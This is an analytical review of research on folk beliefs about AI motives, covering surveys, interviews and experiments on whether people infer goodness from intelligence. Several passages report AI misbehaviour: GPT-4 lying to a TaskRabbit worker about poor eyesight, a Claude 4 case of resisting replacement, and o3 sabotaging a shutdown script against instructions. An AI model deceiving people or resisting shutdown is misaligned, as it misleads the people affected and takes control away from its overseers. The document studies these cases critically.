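Social media posts give an incomplete picture of what people think about AI, though they seem a more direct source because ordinary users write them. Someone who is calm about AI, or has never thought about it, has little reason to post. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), which used a language model to help sort Reddit posts about harm from AI, treats the posts as "partial, distributed and noisy traces" of harms and concerns.

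### Catalogues of objections

Arguments that a superintelligence would be harmless also circulate in the press. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) observes that critics make their case mostly in blog posts, opinion pieces and social media, and that hardly any scholarly work develops it systematically. The paper therefore sets out three of the arguments carefully before judging them.

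In *AI Risk Skepticism*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2021) gives a much longer list, with 35 objections in six groups: priorities, technical matters, AI safety research, ethics, bias, and miscellaneous. Most, such as the objection that superintelligence is too far away to worry about, do not concern motives. But the list includes several of the folk models. Yampolskiy calls the model of kindness through wisdom "Superintelligence is Benevolence" and the machine without wants "AI Can be Just a Tool." He also quotes LeCun defending the objection that drives for self-preservation and control do not appear unless somebody programs them in.

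Yampolskiy answers most objections in a few sentences, and some of the answers are too quick. For example, he cites the orthogonality thesis against the claim that a superintelligence would be benevolent, but the thesis shows only that a superintelligence could lack benevolence.

He compiled his list from earlier lists and published arguments rather than a sample of texts, so it can't show how common any objection is. He is also an advocate who compares denial of AI risk to denial of climate change and suspects that many sceptics in the industry are protecting their careers. A sequel, *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023), sorts objections by the "type of mistaken thinking involved", which leaves no category for valid objections. Both surveys are still useful evidence that these models were circulating among technical people and commentators, in some cases well before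 ChatGPT.

Yampolskiy suggests that AI researchers have seen so many sensational articles that they associate any mention of danger with Hollywood and dismiss it, a reaction he calls "Terminator-aversion". If he is right, the same picture of a metal skeleton could frighten one reader and convince another that the subject is silly, and averaging their responses could show no effect.

### How a test became a story

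In autumn 2024, the historian Yuval Noah Harari went on an American talk show and described a test of OpenAI's model GPT-4. He repeated the story on *The Daily Show*, where the audience gasped, and in *The New York Times*. *Quanta Magazine* later compared his account with the transcripts from the Alignment Research Center, which ran the test.

| Part of the story | Transcripts | Harari's version |
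|---|---|---|
| The task | Researchers told GPT-4 to hire someone to open an account with 2Captcha, a service that solves captcha puzzles | OpenAI gave GPT-4 captcha puzzles to solve |
| The plan | Researchers told GPT-4 that it had an account on Taskrabbit, a site for hiring people | GPT-4 went to a site where it could hire people |
| The disguise | Researchers gave it the name Mary Brown and a credit card | Absent |
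| The contact | Researchers dealt with the worker on its behalf and reminded it what it was doing when it lost track | GPT-4 asked the worker for help |
| The lie | GPT-4 told the suspicious worker that it had a vision impairment | The same |

Each omission makes GPT-4 look more determined. In Harari's version, it meets an obstacle, thinks of a way round it and deceives a stranger to get what it wants. Listeners have to guess why it went to so much trouble, and the obvious answer is that it badly wanted to succeed. But the transcripts show that GPT-4 hired a worker because it was instructed to.

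Harari's version is nearly identical to the one in GPT-4's system card, a document in which OpenAI described the model's training and failures. The card left out the prompts and the human help, so anyone who trusted it would have told the story as he did. In January 2026 he went much further, telling an audience at Davos that recent years had shown that "AI agents can acquire the will to survive". He linked this to evolution, through which, in his view, anything that wants to survive learns to lie.

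Restoring the instructions to the story doesn't remove the lie, because nobody told GPT-4 to claim poor eyesight. Quanta's explanation is that a chatbot produces likely words, and the internet is full of complaints about captchas from people who can't see them. That may well be how GPT-4 came up with the excuse, but the excuse also served the task, and the worker believed it. Harari's claim that GPT-4 could manipulate someone was therefore fairly well supported, though the transcripts don't support the idea that it had a purpose of its own.

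Even writers trying to correct a retelling can get details wrong. On 14 April 2026, Quanta corrected its own article, which had misdescribed how the researchers guided GPT-4.

Hinton's story about the chatbot that resisted replacement also left out the instructions the chatbot had been given. When Quanta asked him about this, he said he had relied on a paragraph in another system card, for Anthropic's Claude 4.

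Quanta suggests that companies may leave such details out because a frightening product sounds powerful. Many journalists now suspect the same. In *Jasmine Sun on what the people building AI really believe* (80000_Hours, 2026), Sun, who reports on the AI industry, says that when she writes about what AI can do, her editors almost always ask whether it is just marketing. She thinks this suspicion has itself become a bias. Her remedy is to ask academics, independent experts and people in both political parties, as well as companies, and to take a danger seriously when many of them agree.

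Some later incidents are harder to explain as obedience. In 2025, Palisade Research, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, reported that OpenAI's model o3 sometimes sabotaged a script meant to shut it down, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. Nobody had told o3 to survive at all costs. Quanta therefore went too far in concluding that we need not fear machines that trick us to avoid shutdown "unless, of course, we tell them to."

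A headline saying that o3 wanted to live would repeat Harari's mistake. The model was working through a set of maths problems, and training that rewards finished work could teach a system to get round interruptions. A fair retelling of any such test would include what the researchers asked for, what they forbade, what help they gave, and how often the behaviour occurred. People tend to leave out the frequency first, because the story is less striking if the model only sometimes did it.

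### Inside the industry

The people who build AI also have folk theories, and they hear many of the same stories. Anthis and colleagues interviewed 44 AI professionals, some of them in both 2021 and 2023, and found that they tended to place AI systems on a scale from tool to coworker. One interviewee, Sergio, dismissed the idea of AI as a coworker as a marketing ploy and said AI was still a tool. Ryan, a researcher at a leading laboratory, thought even advanced systems probably had no overarching goal and compared them to a cacophony of ten million personalities.

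Raymond expected the machine to rebel because of how people treated it. The usual lists of folk models leave out this motive, which is different from wanting power or needing to survive in order to finish a task. He said, with heavy sarcasm, that people were planning to invent something smarter and more powerful than themselves and then enslave it, and asked how well slavery had worked out in the past.

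The interviews show that people who work in AI don't all share one model of what it is. They can't show how common any of these views is, because Anthis and colleagues recruited people through LinkedIn events, half of the participants lived in the United States, and a single researcher coded the transcripts.

Warnings about AI can also backfire inside the industry. Anthis and colleagues point out that "superintelligence is coming, so we need strict regulation" is easily shortened to "superintelligence is coming", which excites investors. They cite Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had been critical in the decision to start the company, although Yudkowsky has spent years trying to stop people from building superintelligent machines.

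Sun interviews researchers at the laboratories that build the most advanced AI systems. She told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, that she talks to them off the record for an hour at a time and asks how they expect AI to change the world. Many expect it to destroy a great many jobs within a few years, and she says it is not uncommon for them to see perhaps a 10% chance that it kills everyone. They carry on because they hope for cures and abundance, think somebody else would build it anyway, or want a share of the proceeds.

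A smaller group doesn't mind if humans lose control. At a conference, one man told Sun that everybody else was worried about what would happen to humans, but he was worried about something else: "what if the monkeys are still running the show?", by which he meant humans. Another influential person said he was much more interested in what AIs would do with each other in a thousand years than in what would happen to humans next year. Sun calls such views "successionist-lite", and the summary of her interview describes a belief in building "humanity's worthy successor".

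This belief is about what a superintelligence would deserve rather than what it would want, but it rests on a similar inference from intelligence. People who expect a wise machine to be kind infer good motives from a powerful mind, while the man at the conference inferred a better claim to the future. Neither conclusion follows from skill at prediction and planning. A paperclip maximiser could run the world very efficiently, but it is hard to see why anyone should want it to. Successionists need to say something about what the successor would value or feel, and Sun's examples suggest that some of them skip this step.

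Yampolskiy had already listed this view in 2021 as "Let the Smarter Beings Win", and remarked that most AI researchers did not realise anyone seriously held it. Richard, one of the professionals Anthis and colleagues interviewed that year, said the most ethical thing we could do would be to perpetuate "fully sapient and sentient intelligence", without saying it had to be human.

Sun stresses that these people are a minority, but she doesn't name them, so nobody can check how prominent they are or ask what they meant. Her interviewer, Zershaaneh Qureshi, wondered whether they were just posturing. Sun accepts some exaggeration, but thinks that jokes let people say what they otherwise couldn't. Her best example is the "permanent underclass", a half-serious idea that anyone without a stake in AI will soon be poor forever. Few people believe it literally, but she has met many young workers who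 took jobs at AI companies because of it. She has no comparable example of someone making a decision because they wanted machines to replace us.

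## Do people infer goodness from intelligence?

The writers who argue that a wise machine would be kind have usually thought about it for a long time. Myers and Everett tested whether people with no theory to defend make the same inference within a minute or two. They ran nine experiments with participants in the United Kingdom, recruited through the website Prolific. They report a total of 3,895 people, though the nine samples they list add up to 3,913. They preregistered their predictions and main analyses, recording them beforehand so that they couldn't try many analyses and report whichever one worked.

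In the first of two designs, separate groups read that experts had rated either the fictional OmegaAI or a man named Tom "extremely high in intelligence" or very low. Participants were asked to suppose that the experts were right and to say how moral, trustworthy and dangerous they expected OmegaAI or Tom to be.

In the second design, the same people rated an agent twice. In most of these experiments, they first read about an agent with very low intelligence, then about a breakthrough that raised it. Tom took a pill that left him "intelligent at a super-human level", while OmegaAI improved through an advance in machine learning. The story changed only the agent's intelligence, so people who then rated the agent as more moral presumably inferred this from its greater intelligence. However, anyone who answers the same questions twice can guess that the researchers are looking for a change.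 Participants in the first design saw only one description, so they had fewer clues about what the researchers were looking for.

### Ratings of morality

Study 1a used separate groups. On a scale from 1 to 7, people who read about the highly intelligent OmegaAI rated its morality 3.49 on average, and those who read about the unintelligent version rated it 2.55. Tom also got a higher rating when he was described as intelligent, 4.85 compared with 4.25.

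Psychologists often express such a difference as an effect size, d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much individual ratings vary). The standard deviation of OmegaAI's ratings was about 1.24, so a difference of 0.94 gives a d of 0.76. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a d of 0.76 means that a random person who read about the intelligent AI will give a higher rating than a random person from the other group about 70% of the time. The description clearly affected the ratings, but the two groups overlapped a lot.

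For the experiments in which people rated an agent twice, Myers and Everett calculated d by dividing the average change in ratings by how much that change varied between people. A small change that nearly everyone makes can therefore produce a large d, so comparing effect sizes across the two designs is risky.

In Study 1b, which used the second design, OmegaAI's morality rating rose from 2.43 to 3.54 after the breakthrough (d = 0.78), while Tom's rose only from 3.99 to 4.22 (d = 0.17). Myers and Everett suggest that people think of human morality as intuitive, so a person can be good without being very clever, but think a machine would have to compute right and wrong. People may also think that Tom's character was settled before he took the pill, but that an upgraded AI is practically a new machine. Either explanation must be consistent with Study 1a, in which the effect of intelligence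 was not clearly larger for the AI than for Tom.

Even after its breakthrough, OmegaAI scored below the middle of the scale, and on a separate question people rated it as less moral than the average person. The same was true in Study 1a. So these ratings don't mean that people expect an intelligent AI to be good. Participants seem to have thought that a very stupid machine would have hardly any morality and a very clever one would have some, which is a much weaker view than that a superintelligence would be kinder than we are.

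Averages also can't show how many people made the inference. A one-point rise in the average could mean that everyone moved by one point, or that a third of them moved by three while the rest didn't move. Both studies measured morality with a single question, "How moral do you think OmegaAI is?", which left participants to decide what "moral" meant. Someone might have rated the intelligent machine higher just because they thought it would know the rules better.

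### Understanding and caring

Myers and Everett dealt with this problem in Studies 2a and 2b by asking three questions about moral competence and three about moral motivation. They also narrowed the meaning of intelligence by telling participants to think only of the agent's ability to reach whatever goal it had. They defined an intelligent AI as one that could "more competently, creatively and effectively achieve its goals". This definition is close to Bostrom's and doesn't specify the goals.

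People still expected the more intelligent agents to care more about doing right. In Study 2a, separate groups rated OmegaAI's moral motivation at an average of 2.77 when its intelligence was low and 4.03 when it was high (d = 0.89). The table gives the results of Study 2b, in which people rated the agent before and after a breakthrough.

| Rating from 1 to 7 | OmegaAI before | OmegaAI after | d | Tom before | Tom after | d |
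|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral competence | 2.22 | 4.73 | 1.52 | 3.22 | 5.63 | 1.54 |
| Moral motivation | 2.76 | 4.51 | 1.07 | 3.94 | 4.78 | 0.56 |
| Trustworthiness | 2.48 | 4.52 | 1.05 | 4.29 | 4.48 | 0.12 |
| Danger | 4.68 | 4.31 | −0.17 | 3.33 | 3.87 | 0.29 |

Participants sensibly expected both agents to gain more understanding than concern. But they still expected substantial gains in concern, with OmegaAI's about twice as large as Tom's. By the end, they considered the AI slightly more morally motivated than the average person. This is much closer to the folk model in which wisdom makes a machine kind.

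The study may have exaggerated the effect because one of its three questions about motivation asked how fair the agent was, and mentioned being unbiased and impartial. People often hear about bias as a technical fault in AI systems, so a participant might expect a more capable system to be less biased without thinking that it cared about anyone.

The other feature is more serious because the description left OmegaAI's goals open, and participants probably filled them in. Most AI products that people know exist to help customers. If participants assumed that OmegaAI was trying to be helpful, they would expect a version that was better at reaching its goals to be more helpful, without inferring good goals from intelligence. Myers and Everett discuss a related possibility, that people trust developers to build ethical machines. They doubt it because nobody designed Tom, and because the breakthrough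 in the story affected only intelligence. But people might also assume that an ordinary man means well. A better test would specify a goal, such as making paperclips, and measure whether people still expected a more intelligent machine to care more about avoiding harm.

Study 3 tested directly whether people think intelligence changes morality. After reading about the same kind of breakthrough, 365 participants rated how it would affect each trait on a slider from −50 (a drastic reduction) to 50 (a drastic increase). On average, they expected OmegaAI's moral competence to rise by 19 points and its moral motivation by 14. The figures for Tom were 19 and 12. People were therefore willing to state the inference openly, although asking how a breakthrough affected someone's morality suggests that it had an effect.

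The same participants seem to have noticed that an agent can understand morality without caring about it. Among participants who expected the same gain in motivation, those who expected a larger gain in competence tended to expect a slightly smaller gain in trustworthiness. They may have been wary of an agent that learned more about morality without coming to care more about it. If so, they had the distinction they needed to avoid inferring goodness from intelligence, but most of them did not apply it to OmegaAI.

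Myers and Everett asked people how familiar they were with AI, and in the later experiments they added a short quiz. Neither measure was strongly related to how moral people thought the agents were. The quiz could not identify people with real expertise, though, because it was easy and most participants in Study 2b answered every question correctly.

*Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* offers some support from a different method, in which participants rated many kinds of AI instead of one invented machine. Ratings of the capacity to think and plan correlated with ratings of moral agency. But an agent with moral agency can do wrong as well as right, so the result fits the idea that people infer moral competence from intelligence but is little evidence about whether they infer kindness.

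### Trust and danger

If people's fear of AI depended only on inferring goodness from intelligence, they would fear a more intelligent AI less. The table shows how an AI's intelligence affected people's ratings in the first eight experiments, including four pilots that Myers and Everett describe in a supplement. The numbers are differences in points on a scale from 1 to 7. For Studies 2a and 2b, the morality column shows ratings of moral motivation.

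| Experiment | What differed or changed | Morality | Trust | Danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot A | Experts say future AI will surpass humans, or that it won't match them | +0.6 | +0.5 | +1.0 |
| Pilot B | AI identifies a promising vaccine, or writes nonsense about one | +0.9 | +1.5 | −0.3 |
| Pilot C | AI like ChatGPT becomes superintelligent | +0.2 | −0.2 | +0.8 |
| Pilot D | Basic autonomous AI becomes superintelligent | +0.4 | +0.4 | +0.9 |
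| Study 1a | AI has extremely high or very low intelligence | +0.9 | +1.6 | 0.0 |
| Study 1b | AI with very low intelligence makes a sudden leap | +1.1 | +1.8 | 0.0 |
| Study 2a | AI is very good or very bad at reaching its goals | +1.3 | +2.0 | −0.1 |
| Study 2b | AI that is bad at reaching its goals makes a sudden leap | +1.8 | +2.0 | −0.4 |

Morality ratings rose every time and trust ratings nearly every time, while danger ratings sometimes rose and sometimes fell. The only statistically significant fall in danger ratings in the main studies was in Study 2b. It is weak evidence, because the data were about equally likely whether or not there was a real change, according to Myers and Everett's calculations. In Study 3, where people answered by moving sliders, they expected OmegaAI's breakthrough to make it 18 points more trustworthy but also 13 points more dangerous (d = 0.46).

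It can make sense to expect a more intelligent machine to be both more trustworthy and more dangerous. Most of us would trust an experienced surgeon more than a nervous student, while knowing that the surgeon could do more damage on purpose and hide it better. Ability and good intentions are both reasons to trust someone, so if people think intelligence brings both, trust should rise. But ability increases danger while good intentions reduce it, so the two effects can cancel out, which is how Myers and Everett explain their mixed results. They point out that a widely used questionnaire about trust in machines counts expecting harm as a lack of trust, which would hide the difference between trust and perceived danger.

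Study 1b allows a rough check of this explanation, because some participants read about an AI that became more moral instead of more intelligent. Its morality rating rose by 3.6 points and its danger rating fell by 1.3, or about 0.35 points of danger for each point of morality. The more intelligent AI's morality rating rose by 1.1 points, so at the same rate its danger rating should have fallen by about 0.4. The danger rating didn't change, possibly because something else about the intelligence, perhaps greater power, raised it by the same amount.

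The same calculation fails in the pilots. When Myers and Everett described an AI like ChatGPT that became "super moral", its morality rating rose by almost two points but its danger rating didn't change. Pilot D had much the same result. The AI in Study 1b started with very low morality, and moral improvement may reassure people only when the AI was bad to begin with.

The starting point probably mattered for intelligence too. In the main studies, people rated the danger of the AI with very low intelligence between 4.4 and 4.7, slightly higher than that of the ChatGPT-like AI in Pilot C. They presumably worried that an unintelligent machine would make serious mistakes. If it became intelligent, they could worry less about its mistakes but more about its power, and the two changes might cancel out. When an already capable AI became superintelligent, there were fewer mistakes left to prevent,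 and the danger rating rose by 0.8 points. Study 3 doesn't fit this account well, because its AI also started out very unintelligent and people still expected the danger to grow. Asking them directly about a change may have made them think harder about what the machine could now do.

Pilot C is the closest of the nine experiments to the situation that worries writers on AI risk, because it starts with roughly the AI of its day and ends with a superintelligence. It had the weakest effect on perceived morality (d = 0.22) and a much larger effect on perceived danger (d = 0.80). Trust fell slightly, although Myers and Everett write that intelligence increased it in every study. They also warn that inferring goodness from intelligence could lead people to underestimate the risks of AI. That is possible, since people might have been even more afraid without the inference, but participants in Pilot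 C did not find a superintelligence reassuring.

People did not find superhuman intelligence reassuring in a human either. The article states at one point that higher intelligence reduced fear of humans, but the averages in the supplement show the opposite. In all four studies that asked people to rate Tom's dangerousness from 1 to 7, the ratings were higher on average when he was more intelligent, though the difference in Study 1a was small enough to be due to chance.

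None of the experiments included a question about why the AI might be dangerous. A participant who chose 5 out of 7 might have imagined an AI that turned on people, a criminal who used AI to write computer viruses, or an accident in a hospital. The answers about danger therefore can't show how much of the fear came from beliefs about what the AI itself would want.

### Halo effects

The halo effect is the tendency to let one good quality in a person influence judgments of their other qualities. In 1920, the psychologist Edward Thorndike reported that when people rated their subordinates on separate traits, such as intelligence and character, the ratings were too closely correlated to be independent. In 1977, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson showed students a video of a lecturer who acted either warmly or coldly. Students who saw the warm version found his appearance and accent more appealing,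 and they denied that liking him had influenced these ratings.

The halo effect can also run from morality to competence. Myers and Everett cite experiments from 2018 in which Jennifer Stellar and Robb Willer found that people judged someone who had behaved immorally to be less competent, even though they said moral character should be irrelevant to job performance. Myers and Everett found a similar effect in Study 1a. Participants rated Tom's intelligence at 3.8 when they read that he had very low morality, and at 5.2 when they read that his morality was extremely high. The difference for OmegaAI was smaller, 4.7 against 5.3, perhaps because people find it easier to imagine an intelligent machine without morals than an intelligent person without them.

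Myers and Everett doubt that the whole effect is a halo, in which praise of OmegaAI's intelligence improves people's opinion of everything else about it. People expected intelligence to improve moral competence more than moral motivation, and the strength of the inference depended on its direction and on whether the agent was human. These are good reasons to think that a halo isn't the only cause, but it could still be a partial one, since a halo need not affect every trait equally. The danger ratings are stronger evidence against a halo, because people who simply felt better about an intelligent machine should have rated it as safer. In Pilot C, participants rated it as slightly more moral but much more dangerous.

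Researchers could distinguish a halo effect from an inference based on intelligence by describing an AI as having a good trait unrelated to thinking, such as a beautiful voice. If people also expected that AI to care more about avoiding harm, a halo effect would be the better explanation. None of the nine experiments included such a comparison.

### Enhanced humans and calculating machines

Research on people who improve their own minds with technology seems to contradict the inference from intelligence to goodness. *Treatments approved, boosts eschewed* (Koverola, Kunnari and colleagues, 2022) reports six vignette experiments about brain implants for memory, intelligence and emotional stability. People generally approved of implants that treated an illness or brought someone up to the best human performance, but were more opposed to implants that gave superhuman ability. *Human or Robot?*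 (Castelo, Schmitt and Sarvary, 2019) reports that people dehumanised those who used products to raise their mental abilities above normal levels, denying them emotion and likening them to robots. They did not do this to people who used the same products to restore lost abilities.

Myers and Everett suggest that brain enhancement offends people's sense of what is pure and natural, an objection that wouldn't apply to AI because people don't expect it to be natural. Some of the evidence fits this explanation. Koverola and colleagues found that people who condemned the implants tended to be more easily disgusted by sexual matters and to put more weight on values such as loyalty and purity, while people familiar with science fiction approved more.

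But Tom also became superhumanly intelligent by artificial means, and participants rated him as slightly more moral afterwards. The results may be compatible because Tom started out with very low intelligence, so his pill was partly a treatment, which people tend to approve of, and partly an enhancement. If he had started with ordinary intelligence, participants might have rated him as less moral after he became superhuman. The studies also measured different things, since people can disapprove of an implant without thinking that the person who has it is bad.

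The finding about robots still matters for AI because, if people think of extreme intelligence as cold, they could expect a superintelligence to follow moral rules without feeling anything for the people those rules protect. Participants in Studies 2a and 2b were asked whether OmegaAI was concerned about harm and motivated to help, but not whether it would feel sympathy.

In *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, Myers and Everett report four studies with 2,604 participants about AI systems that give moral advice. Utilitarians judge actions by their overall consequences, so they may accept harming one person to save several. Participants expected artificial advisors to be more utilitarian than human ones, and they distrusted utilitarian advisors. Someone could therefore believe that a more intelligent AI would care more about doing good overall and still fear that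 it would harm them to help others. A rating of how moral a machine is combines judgments about how much it cares and what it cares about.

Myers and Everett cite a 2026 study by Scott Claessens and Everett of AI in general and 20 existing AI products. People trusted the systems more if they saw them as reliable and competent, and also if they saw them as ethical and sincere. In the nine experiments, telling people about a machine's competence changed what they thought of its ethics, so the two judgments aren't independent.

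The same two researchers ran all nine experiments, recruiting participants in one country through the same site. Others can reanalyse the data, but that can't show whether people in Japan or Brazil would answer the same way. The data record gives the project's alternative title as "The moral illusion of artificial intelligence", but whether the inference is an illusion depends on how intelligence and moral behaviour are related in real machines.

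### Is it a reasonable guess?

People know some real AI systems, and in those systems greater ability does often come with more acceptable moral judgments. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, tested 75 versions and settings of language models on the Moral Machine, a set of dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash. An earlier project had collected 40 million decisions about such dilemmas from people around the world. Takemoto measured how much each of nine factors affected a model's choices, such as the ages of the people at risk and whether they were crossing the road legally. The distance D between a model's pattern of choices and the average human pattern shrank as the model's size S grew:

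D ∝ S<sup>−0.10</sup>

Size means the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. A model ten times as large is about 21% closer to the human pattern, because 10<sup>−0.10</sup> is about 0.79. The formula predicts that the largest model in the sample, roughly 3,700 times the size of the smallest, would be about 56% closer. Size explained about half of the variation between models. Models that reasoned at length before answering also came closer to human choices, and the reasoning helped small models the most.

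A model can match human choices without being moral. The nine factors include social status and physical fitness, so a model that matched people perfectly would reproduce any prejudice they had about whom to save. The dilemmas also test what a model chooses in a story, which is closer to moral competence than to moral motivation.

Other tests are less encouraging. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (Kim and Flanigan, 2026) examined how nine language models responded when a user claimed that experts or most people disagreed with the model's answer. More capable models were better at resisting misleading pressure on factual questions, but not on moral ones. On moral questions, GPT-4o abandoned benchmark-matching answers 13% of the time, compared with about 12% for a tiny Llama model that did little better than chance on factual questions.

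In the moral half of this study, however, the models did about as well as chance before anyone put pressure on them. They chose the answer the benchmark counted as correct on only about half of the two-option questions. If their judgments had so little to do with the answer key, one would expect pressure towards the key to have the same effect as pressure away from it. Kim and Flanigan found that the results persisted when they looked only at answers the models gave with high confidence, but confidence doesn't make the key a good measure of morality. The models are also old by the standards of late 2026. The study gives more reason to distrust a single moral benchmark than to think that capable models are no more moral than weak ones.

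A model's explanations can also make it seem more moral than its choices do. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) compares the moral reasoning of language models with a theory of human development in which people progress through stages, from avoiding punishment towards following general principles. Most adults reason at the fourth stage. Explanations from models of all sizes clustered at the highest stages, but some models gave these explanations for choices that belonged to a lower stage. A user who read only the explanation might well conclude that the model cared about justice.

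Myers and Everett accept that more capable models tend to match human moral judgments better, but they attribute this mainly to deliberate training. Developers reward models for answers that people approve of, give them written principles, and search for ways they misbehave. A capable model without such training would not behave as well, and developers or users can train the good behaviour out of a model that has it. On this view, people who expect a smarter AI to be more moral are often right about current products but for the wrong reason, and they could be wrong if a company cut back on safety work to keep up with its competitors.

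We can't tell from Takemoto's data how much of the improvement comes from training. Takemoto preferred models that developers had already trained to follow instructions or hold conversations, because versions without this training often give unreliable answers. Larger models may also have received better training. The statistical analysis accounted for model family and release date, but neither directly measures how much work went into making a model behave well.

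Intelligence and training may also work together. A model that understands what people mean by cruelty can probably learn more from an instruction not to be cruel than a model that only recognises the word. Intelligence would then make it easier for developers to produce a well-behaved model, if they tried. It could also help the model find answers that look good to its graders. In either case, predicting how a more intelligent AI will behave requires knowing how its developers trained it.

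Myers and Everett worry that people who think intelligence brings goodness will see less need for safety work, and that this belief will become less accurate as a result. They didn't ask participants what rules or safety measures they wanted, so this is a political prediction, not a finding. Their vignettes also don't describe how developers trained OmegaAI. Telling half the participants in an experiment that the developers had done no safety training could show whether people think intelligence itself makes a machine good or just assume that someone has trained it to be good.

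## The reasons members of the public give

The ratings of OmegaAI's morality show what people infer about a machine's motives when psychologists ask about them, but not whether people think about motives when they decide how much to fear AI. To find that out, researchers have to let people explain their opinions in their own words.

### Why some people reject the extinction warning

In 2023, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement saying that the world should treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The same year, Rethink Priorities showed the statement to 1,101 American adults on Prolific and asked them to explain their reaction briefly. Its study, *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, sorts the answers of the 342 people who disagreed, about 31% of the sample, into themes.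 One answer could count towards several themes.

| Theme | Share of those who disagreed | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% | 123 |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23.4% | 80 |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% | 74 |
| AI will be under our control | 8.8% | 30 |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% | 30 |
| AI is not capable of causing harm | 5% | 17 |
| The fear is science fiction | 2.9% | 10 |
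| AI has no body | 0.6% | 2 |

The most common reason was about other dangers more than about AI. Many people objected to the statement's comparison of AI with nuclear war and pandemics. One wrote, "It's not nuclear war bad". Others thought climate change was more urgent, and younger people gave reasons of this kind more often than older people (43% against 28%). Someone who considers AI less dangerous than nuclear war may still consider it very dangerous.

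The people who answered "not yet" were mostly judging the AI they knew. One complained, "I can't even get Siri to reliable dictate my text messages". AI has improved greatly since 2023, so fewer people should now answer "not yet", unless they have found another reason to.

The themes of control and incapacity come closest to the folk model of a machine without wants. One person wrote that "AI will always rely on humans." Another thought AI systems were unlikely to have a reason to take over because "they don't experience actual emotion". Together, the two themes account for at most 47 people, about 4% of the whole sample, and fewer if some answers fell under both.

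Some of those 47 people did not have this model in mind. The control theme groups the belief that a program can only do what people program it to do with the belief that governments and companies will regulate AI properly. Someone could hold the second belief and still think that an unregulated machine would try to take over. One person asked why nobody could just shut off the computer running a dangerous AI, but this is a good objection only if the AI would not prevent the shutdown.

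But the 4% leaves out people who expressed the tool view in answers the researchers put in other categories. For example, one person who rejected the idea of extinction called AI "a tool that can be used for harm". The researchers also counted only what people explicitly wrote, so the figure shows how rarely people volunteer this view as a reason, and many more may take it for granted.

### Kind and wise machines

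None of the eight themes covers an AI that would be kind or wise. The researchers reported a theme that only two people raised, so they would probably have reported this one if several people had mentioned it, though they might have counted an isolated mention as a benefit. If nobody mentioned it, a standard statistical rule (three divided by the number of answers) suggests that fewer than about 1% of similar people would. The closest published answer came from one of the two people who pointed out that AI has no body, who added, "I also don't understand why AI would want us to be extinct". This person doubted that AI would be hostile, which fits an indifferent AI as well as a kind one.

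More people may believe that wisdom brings kindness than gave it as a reason. The statement did not mention superintelligence, and most people who wrote a sentence or two about it had no reason to consider what a machine much wiser than humans would be like. People also tend to stop at the first reason that seems sufficient. Someone who thinks climate change is more urgent can disagree with the statement without deciding what an AI would want.

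Rethink Priorities didn't formally analyse the answers of people who agreed with the statement, many of whom just repeated that AI was risky. The study therefore doesn't show how many of them imagined a machine that wanted to survive or rule.

Some people do describe AI as kindly when researchers ask a different question. In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like..." and collected 11,790 usable answers between May 2023 and August 2024. They used software to group similar answers, then merged the groups by hand into 20 types. The most common comparisons were to a tool (10%), a brain (10%), a search engine (9%), an assistant (8%) and a robot (8%). One person called AI "a wise old friend", and comparisons to teachers, friends, gods and folklore characters such as fairy godmothers made up about 7% together.

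Most of these people seem to have been describing how useful a product was rather than predicting how a superintelligence would treat them. Some who pictured a superior being did not expect it to be good. One compared AI to a tame wolf, which is friendly for now, and another to a deity that would "lack the empathy and morality that keep decisions fair".

Cheng and colleagues also report that the metaphors became 41% warmer over the period, while the competence they implied fell by 8%. A program scored warmth by comparing each metaphor with lists of warm and cold words. It oddly rated "It grinds my gears" and "Shoddy thief" as warm, but gave a negative score to a comparison with "a forever friend". Such errors may partly cancel out over thousands of answers. The growing share of people who compared AI to a friend, a teacher or an assistant is better evidence that attitudes were warming, because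 anyone can check it by reading the answers.

Some people who rely on chatbots describe them as kind in much stronger terms. For Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, a version of the company's chatbot Claude interviewed 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries and 70 languages during one week in December 2025. A Ukrainian soldier said that "my AI friends" had pulled them back to life when death was close. A bereaved woman said that Claude, unlike real people, had unlimited patience and understood her pain. Everyone in the study had chosen to use Claude and to talk to it about AI, so they were probably fonder of chatbots than most people are. These accounts still show how someone could come to expect kindness from a machine because one had treated them well, even if they had no theory about intelligence.

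People are doubtful when researchers ask them directly about moral superiority. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, participants rated how likely it was that a computer could ever surpass a human in moral intelligence. On a scale from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("extremely"), the average was 2.62, slightly below the midpoint, "somewhat". This is compatible with Myers and Everett's finding, since a person can expect a clever machine to be more moral than a stupid one and still doubt that it would ever be more moral than a human.

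### Tools, assistants and the unknown

Other researchers have looked for folk theories with factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of items people tend to rate alike. If people who agree that AI is like a servant also tend to agree that it is like a secretary, the two ratings may reflect one underlying belief. In research published in 2024, psychologists collected metaphors from 99 people and analysed ratings from 267. The three main beliefs they found about AI were that it is something unknown, an assistant or a machine. The beliefs about robots were that they are assistants, companions or tools.

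These beliefs fit the tool view, since an assistant and a tool both serve someone else's purposes. The belief that AI is unknown is harder to classify. A person who holds it may have no theory of what AI wants, and could be frightened for that reason. When the same psychologists asked about robots for companionship, education and medicine, people's beliefs were mostly about what the robots could do and how they would affect society.

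Factor analysis can find only beliefs that the survey items cover. Ratings of metaphors for today's AI cannot show whether people think a superintelligence would get bored. The researchers also chose the names of the factors, and "the machines" could cover both people who think a machine wants nothing and people who think of a machine as cold.

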